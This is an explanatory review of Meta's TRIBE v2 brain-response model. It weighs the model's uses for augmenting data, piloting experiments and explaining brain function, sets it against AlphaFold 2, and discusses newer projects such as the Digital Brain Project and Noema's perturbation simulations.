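Rodrigues (2026), in *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, tested how well TRIBE v2's predicted brain responses forecast whether people will later recognise a short clip. The study compared them with embeddings from V-JEPA 2, the video network that TRIBE v2 uses. This control is important because TRIBE v2 calculates its predictions from the stimulus, so they can't contain information about the clip that its inputs lack. At best, the model can put the information in its inputs into a more useful form.

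The results went in opposite directions on two collections of clips:

| Collection | Clips | Predicted brain response | V-JEPA 2 embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memento10k | 499 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| VideoMem | 820 | 0.415 | 0.368 |

The scores are rank correlations with how memorable the clips were. Rodrigues had planned in advance to test the hypothesis that the brain response would score highest on Memento10k, and reports that it did not. This result is more striking because TRIBE v2's training data include brain responses to clips from Memento10k.

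The predicted brain maps' advantage on VideoMem could come partly from a larger video network. The control embeddings have 1,024 numbers, while those of the V-JEPA 2 network inside TRIBE v2 have 1,408, so Rodrigues probably used a smaller version of the network as the control. Neither study gives a good reason to prefer the predicted brain maps to ordinary video embeddings for predicting behaviour.

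### Augmenting, piloting or replacing?

Data augmentation has the best support. Benchetrit and colleagues measured its benefit on real recordings, and anyone who uses it can do the same, so they can tell from the decoder's score on real data if the synthetic responses are poor. But the evidence covers only image decoding in eight people, and each new project would have to find its own best mixture of real and synthetic data.

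It is reasonable to use the model to pilot some experiments, which means trying out a design before scanning anyone. Its predictions can be useful even when many are wrong. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas for experiments, 20 of which would show a real effect in people. The model correctly predicts 16 of these, but also predicts an effect for 24 of the 80 ideas that wouldn't work. If the laboratory scans people only for these 40 ideas, 40% of its studies will succeed instead of 20%, but it will miss four real effects. If it publishes the 40 predictions without scanning anyone, 24 of them will be wrong. No study has yet measured the model's actual false-alarm rate, which determines how useful such screening is.

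The tests so far suggest that the model is better suited to experiments that depend on what is in a picture or recording, such as faces, motion or speech. Strawa advises against using it for experiments that depend on the position of an image or the pitch of a sound. It is also a poor guide to experiments in which people make decisions, because it treats the brain as a passive observer, as d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge.

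A pilot study normally also helps researchers decide how many people to scan. For a difference between two conditions, a common approximation is

n ≈ 7.8 · (σ / δ)²

where δ is the average difference, σ is its standard deviation across people and n gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level. TRIBE v2 offers a rough estimate of δ but none of σ, because it predicts the same response for everyone. It can help choose the stimuli, but not the sample size.

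Simulated experiments are quick to run, so researchers can also easily try hundreds of contrasts and keep the most interesting one. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes an AI research platform that guards against this. The platform searched for questions about TRIBE v2's internal representations, settled on the analysis for one of them, and then tested it on new stimuli. Testing on new stimuli reduces the risk that a finding depends on the original ones, but it can't reveal an error in TRIBE v2 itself, because the new stimuli go through the same model.

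The results don't support replacing participants with the model, even where its predictions look precise. In the chart study, Nasirzadeh Orang and While calculated a 95% confidence interval for each predicted difference. The model got the direction wrong in three regions, and all three intervals excluded zero. The interval for the left superior parietal lobule, for example, was 0.031 to 0.047, although people showed a difference in the opposite direction. The intervals measure how consistent the predictions are across pairs of charts, so adding more charts would narrow them without bringing them closer to the human result.

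## Does predicting brain responses explain how the brain works?

A model could predict every scan perfectly without explaining how the brain produces its responses. D'Ascoli and colleagues hope TRIBE v2 will help with both prediction and explanation. They describe cognitive neuroscience as split into specialties, with researchers separately linking motion to area V5, faces to the fusiform gyrus and written words to the visual word-form area. These findings are solid but hard to combine, and a single model that covers all of them could unify the field.

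The TRIBE v2 paper sets four requirements for a model of brain responses. It should cover the whole brain across many kinds of experiment, predict at least as well as specialised methods, work on new experiments without retraining, and let researchers examine its components to see how the brain's functions are organised. An explanation of how the brain works would have to come mostly from the fourth, and the evidence that the model meets it is the weakest. The main evidence is that five components of the model's final layer resemble known brain networks.

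D'Ascoli and colleagues also expect these models to become "indispensable tools" for testing theories and choosing experiments. Suppose one theory is that a patch of the temporal lobe responds to speech, and another is that it responds to people interacting. Most film scenes can't distinguish between these theories, because people usually interact by talking. A laboratory could quickly find a promising experiment by running thousands of clips through TRIBE v2, including silent quarrels and weather forecasts, and picking those for which the model predicts a clear difference in that patch. It would still need to scan people watching those clips to test the theories, because the model learned from films in which speech and interaction nearly always went together.

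### The comparison with protein structure

D'Ascoli and colleagues compare the move to large brain models to a recent change in structural biology. They cite AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists had spent decades working out these shapes one protein at a time. AlphaFold 2 was trained on their results and could then predict shapes that nobody had measured.

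Like AlphaFold 2, TRIBE v2 learned from data that many laboratories had collected for their own purposes, and researchers can use its predictions to decide what to measure next.

The two systems differ more in what they predict. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape, which structural biologists wanted to know and which helps explain what the protein does, such as which molecules it can bind. The BOLD signal that TRIBE v2 predicts is only a clue to what neuroscientists want to know. AlphaFold 2 was also far more accurate. Many of its predictions came close to laboratory measurements, while the first TRIBE explained about 29% of the explainable variance, based on its published noise ceiling. AlphaFold 2 also gives a confidence estimate for each part of a predicted shape, so biologists can tell which parts to trust, while TRIBE v2's maps include no such estimates.

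AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but doesn't explain the physical steps by which the protein folds. If TRIBE v2 became as successful as AlphaFold 2, neuroscientists would have an extremely useful tool but might still not know how the brain computes its responses.

### The debate over foundation models

Meta is one of several organisations working on foundation models of the brain, large networks trained on vast amounts of brain data. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) puts the total investment at tens of millions of dollars. On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault about whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps explain how the brain works, and whether that understanding requires modelling the body.

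Whether prediction counts as explanation has become a pressing question because standards in neuroscience have changed. Neuroscientists traditionally looked for causes, while machine-learning researchers built systems that predict well. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes how each field has been adopting the other's aims and methods. Brain-Score, for example, evaluates models by how well they predict neural responses.

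Some researchers doubt that predicting brain responses accurately does much to explain how the brain works. Tatiana Engel, who fits flexible models to neural activity, wondered how sure anyone can be that the best-scoring model reflects the brain's underlying logic, according to Nautilus. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University said, "You can't explain one black box with another black box," in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026).

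Mineault (2026) is more hopeful. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault credits advances in AI with giving neuroscientists better tools and models for understanding the brain, but warns that turning neuroscience into treatments is still hard. One answer to Pavlick is that an artificial black box is much easier to inspect than a biological one. Researchers can read every number inside TRIBE v2, delete any part of it and run the same clip a thousand times without fatigue or memory of earlier runs affecting the results.

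The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* offers another reason for optimism. Some of these models learn from several animals, brain areas or tasks and then predict activity in new ones. This suggests that neural activity has common elements, much as different writers use the same letters and grammar. TRIBE v2 also transfers from 25 people to hundreds of others, but this is weaker evidence for a shared neural code. It predicts responses from the stimulus, and everyone who watches a film gets the same stimulus, so some of the common structure may be in the film.

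### Tracking the same thing in different ways

A specific version of Engel's question applies to TRIBE v2 because the model's features come from networks trained on video, speech and text. A good fit may show only that the brain and the networks respond to the same properties of the film.

As an invented example, suppose a brain region counts the faces on screen, while a feature in a video network counts bodies:

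| Scene | Brain region | Network feature |
|---|---|---|
| Empty platform | 0 | 0 |
| Two people facing the camera | 2 | 2 |
| Four people facing the camera | 4 | 4 |
| Four people seen from behind | 0 | 4 |

In a film where the first three kinds of scene are equally common and the fourth makes up 1% of scenes, the two columns have a correlation of 0.97. An encoding model that used this feature would look nearly perfect, and a researcher might conclude that the region counts bodies. If all four kinds were equally common, the correlation would be 0.45.

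The Algonauts competition results suggest that models like TRIBE v2 have this problem, since the leading entries had very different designs but nearly the same scores. They can't all work the way the brain does, so the scores are little help in judging which of them comes closest. TRIBE v2 also can't be a literal account of listening, because its audio embeddings can contain information from later in the soundtrack, which a listener hasn't heard yet.

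Shimizu and colleagues' study of speech models supports the same conclusion, because familiar properties of speech accounted for most of what the models could predict.

*Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) notes that two models can make identical predictions for every stimulus and still represent the information differently. The study tests for this using recordings of individual neurons in the visual cortex. An ordinary encoding model can use many of a network's units to predict one neuron, but the study allows only a small number, k, and chooses them with a statistical method called lasso. A small k is enough if the network has a unit that behaves like the neuron, but not if the network spreads the same information over hundreds of units.

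TRIBE v2 uses all 1,152 of its features to predict the response at each vertex, and each feature can combine thousands of numbers from the source networks. The same encoding score could come from a single feature that closely matches a brain response or from a mixture of hundreds that happens to match it. The sparse test would help only partly, because the signal at a vertex already pools the activity of a huge number of neurons.

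A more demanding test is to use the model to control neural activity. In October 2026, Prince, Wang and colleagues did this with leading models of the primate visual cortex, as described in the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026). They used each model to generate series of images intended to drive a neuron to 11 different firing rates, some far outside its usual range, then showed the images to monkeys while recording the neurons. Models that had seemed equally good at predicting responses differed in how well they could control them.

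Researchers can also search for stimuli on which models disagree. The Columbia neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte discusses this approach in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). In the example with faces and bodies, a researcher would show mostly people seen from behind. A few minutes of these scenes could distinguish the two accounts better than hours of ordinary film.

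### From a prediction to a testable explanation

A predictive model can lead to an explanation even if it isn't one itself. Microsoft's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* describes a method, GCT, that uses one this way for language. Researchers first use a predictive model to form a short explanation of what a brain area responds to, such as mentions of clock times. A language model then writes new stories designed to activate that area, and people listen to them in a scanner. If the explanation is wrong, the area should not respond as predicted.

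The method confirmed some known preferences and separated neighbouring place-processing regions that researchers had long considered interchangeable. It also found tiny areas in the prefrontal cortex that respond to dialogue, clock times or measurements. These are discoveries about people because the last step used real brains. Unlike a matrix with 24 million weights, they are also explanations that researchers can state in a sentence and try to refute.

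GCT explains what an area responds to, but not how it does so. An area could respond to clock times because it recognises particular words, represents quantities or helps to plan a schedule. Further stories could narrow down these possibilities, for example by comparing "half past three" with "three and a half metres", but would still leave open how neurons carry out the computation.

TRIBE v2 could supply the initial predictions for a similar method that covers films as well as stories. D'Ascoli and colleagues compared its predictions with existing findings, but did not use them to test a new explanation on people.

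Research on mice comes closer to explaining mechanisms. Stanford Medicine (2025) reports on a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex, which predicts the activity of individual neurons. Researchers already knew that similar neurons tend to connect, and they used a twin to study this tendency in detail. Such a study also needs measurements of real connections, because a model of responses can't reveal the wiring by itself. TRIBE v2 has no comparable wiring data and doesn't model individual neurons.

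Researchers have also begun to examine this kind of model the way physiologists examine an animal. *How Neural is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2025) studied a leading foundation model of the mouse visual cortex by showing it simple controlled stimuli and recording how each artificial "neuron" responded over time. The study then used these responses to assess how biologically plausible the model's inner workings were, which goes beyond checking whether its final predictions are correct.

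In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) similarly suggests that researchers disturb pretrained AI models and change them step by step, as biologists do with laboratory animals. Toneva acknowledges that nobody built these models to explain the brain. In one technique, brain-tuning, researchers adjust a language model so that its internal representations more closely match brain recordings. TRIBE v2 does not use brain-tuning, because its source networks stay frozen.

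### What a passive observer leaves out

D'Ascoli and colleagues consider it a fundamental limitation that TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive observer. The model receives a film and produces brain maps, but no decisions, speech or movements. The second question in Brunton and Mineault's debate relates to this limitation. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* criticises the common habit of modelling the brain as an isolated machine that takes in and puts out abstract information, as if it could exist without a body.

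The body matters because actions change what the brain receives next. If x(t) is what a person senses at time t and a(t) is what the person does, then

x(t + 1) = g(x(t), a(t))

where g describes how the world and the body respond. A person catching a ball keeps moving, and each movement changes the view of the ball. A film is the special case in which a(t) has no effect on the next frame. Even then, viewers choose where to look, and TRIBE v2 has no information about their eye movements.

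How much of the body a model needs depends on what it is supposed to explain. A model of how people recognise a voice can probably leave out arms and legs, but a model of how they catch a ball has to include them, because more films would not make up for the missing actions.

The model also has no input for touch, smell or balance. It still predicts a signal in areas that process touch, because its maps cover the entire cortex, but those predictions can reflect only what is predictable from the video, audio and text. If someone brushed a viewer's hand during the film, the prediction would not change.

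The slowness of fMRI also limits what TRIBE v2 can explain about cause. If one brain region becomes active 50 milliseconds before another, the first may be sending information to the second. But in an fMRI recording, both seem to respond at once, so TRIBE v2 can't recover their order.

### Recording people while they act

Meta is funding the Digital Brain Project, whose new recordings could help with the first of these limits. Rothschild Hospital Foundation's *The Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes plans to record people as they play games, solve problems and make decisions. The foundation, a Paris hospital, coordinates the project with the Université de Montréal. In July 2026, it announced that nine research teams would receive up to $500,000 each and that the total budget would grow to $15 million. The project plans to publish its anonymised data and the models built from them.

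In a game, the player's choices help determine what appears on screen, so a model of the player's brain must either be given those choices or predict them. The recordings will make it possible to train such a model. Some teams will still concentrate on perception. Kriegeskorte's laboratory plans to use its grant for 7-tesla fMRI and better models of visual processing (Kriegeskorte Lab, *New Grant from Meta for the Digital Brain Project*, 2026).

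The Stanford Digital Brain Project is a separate effort, despite the similar name. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the project's researchers hope to collect about 14,000 hours of data from roughly 100 people over five years, with money from private donors. They would collect about 140 hours per person, compared with an average of 18 for the people in TRIBE v2's training data. The article also notes doubts about whether the project is feasible and how useful it will be to science.

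Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out ten rounds of experiments, each adding another area of mental function. In the first, participants will watch and listen to scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. This gives the project's model both behaviour and brain activity to predict. Researchers will also be able to compare responses to scenes a person remembers with responses to scenes they forget. TRIBE v2 can't represent this difference because it predicts the same response to a scene whether or not the person remembers it.

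The Stanford researchers will address the problem of timing by combining 7-tesla fMRI with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the tiny magnetic fields that electrical currents in neurons produce outside the head. MEG is precise to the millisecond but has trouble showing where a signal comes from, while fMRI locates signals well but times them poorly (Chan, 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*). The project uses a wearable version of MEG that allows more natural movement than the conventional kind.

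The participants will have the two kinds of scan one after the other. Their attention may drift in one session and not in the other, or they may remember a scene from the first. The model will therefore have to combine recordings of similar events rather than of the same event.

The institute nevertheless hypothesises that fitting the model to both kinds of recording and to behaviour will give it a higher resolution than either scanner, rivalling that of electrodes inside the brain. This is ambitious, because many different patterns of neural activity can produce the same signals outside the head. The extra recordings will rule out some of these patterns, but showing that the model's pattern is the right one would require comparing it with electrode recordings. The institute does plan to test the model on new conditions, on other groups' data and against simpler models. As of 11 November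 2026, the researchers were still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

### Predicting what happens when a region changes

The Stanford researchers also want to predict what happens when someone disturbs the brain's activity. Daniel Yamins, one of the project's scientists, gives the example of working out where to disturb a brain's activity to move it from a diseased state to a healthy one.

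TRIBE v2 can't show how one brain region affects another. D'Ascoli and colleagues write that it offers a platform for "interpreting neural function through intervention", but researchers can only change the stimulus or the artificial network. The model has no connections between brain regions. Its final layer calculates each vertex separately, so setting the face area's predicted activity to zero leaves the predictions for all other vertices unchanged. In a real brain, silencing the face area could affect any region that receives signals from it.

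*Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (2026) points out that researchers mostly evaluate foundation models of human brain activity on tasks such as filling in missing signals, forecasting the next few moments or classifying recordings. A model can do well on all of these and still be wrong about the effects of brain stimulation, which depend on the stimulator's settings and differ from person to person. The paper uses "perturbational validity" to mean a model's ability to preserve the way brain activity depends on stimulation.

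*Noema* (Adeli, 2026), released on 1 December by a member of the Stanford team, takes a step in this direction. It presents a transformer trained on 7-tesla fMRI recordings of people looking at images. The model can predict the brain's response to an image, or fill in the rest of the response when given the image and part of the activity. Researchers can use the second ability to simulate a disturbance. They give the model an image, change the activity it predicts for one region, and have it predict how the other regions would respond.

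Adeli checked these simulations against recordings of people viewing the same image several times. Responses vary between viewings, and some regions tend to vary together. Noema's simulated responses reproduced these correlations better than those from a ridge regression that Adeli disturbed in the same way. This is a better check than comparing responses to different images, because the correlations can't come from differences between images.

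But two regions can vary together without influencing each other. For example, suppose regions A and B both become more active when a viewer is alert:

A = c + n₁ and B = c + n₂

where c is the effect of alertness, n₁ and n₂ are independent noise, and all three have a variance of 1. Now suppose instead that A drives B:

B = 0.5 · A + e

where A has a variance of 2 and e is independent noise with a variance of 1.5. If all the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, recordings from the two brains would look the same, but the brains would react differently to stimulation:

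| | Shared alertness | A drives B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average change in B when A happens to be 1 unit higher | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average change in B when an experimenter raises A by 1 unit | 0 | 0.5 |

A model that learns only from recordings of A and B cannot distinguish between the two brains. If it predicts that raising A by 1 unit will raise B by 0.5, the prediction will be right for one brain and wrong for the other. Adeli reasonably suggests using Noema to screen hypotheses about how regions interact. Testing its predictions would require stimulating a region in people, for instance with magnetic pulses through the skull, and measuring how the other regions respond.
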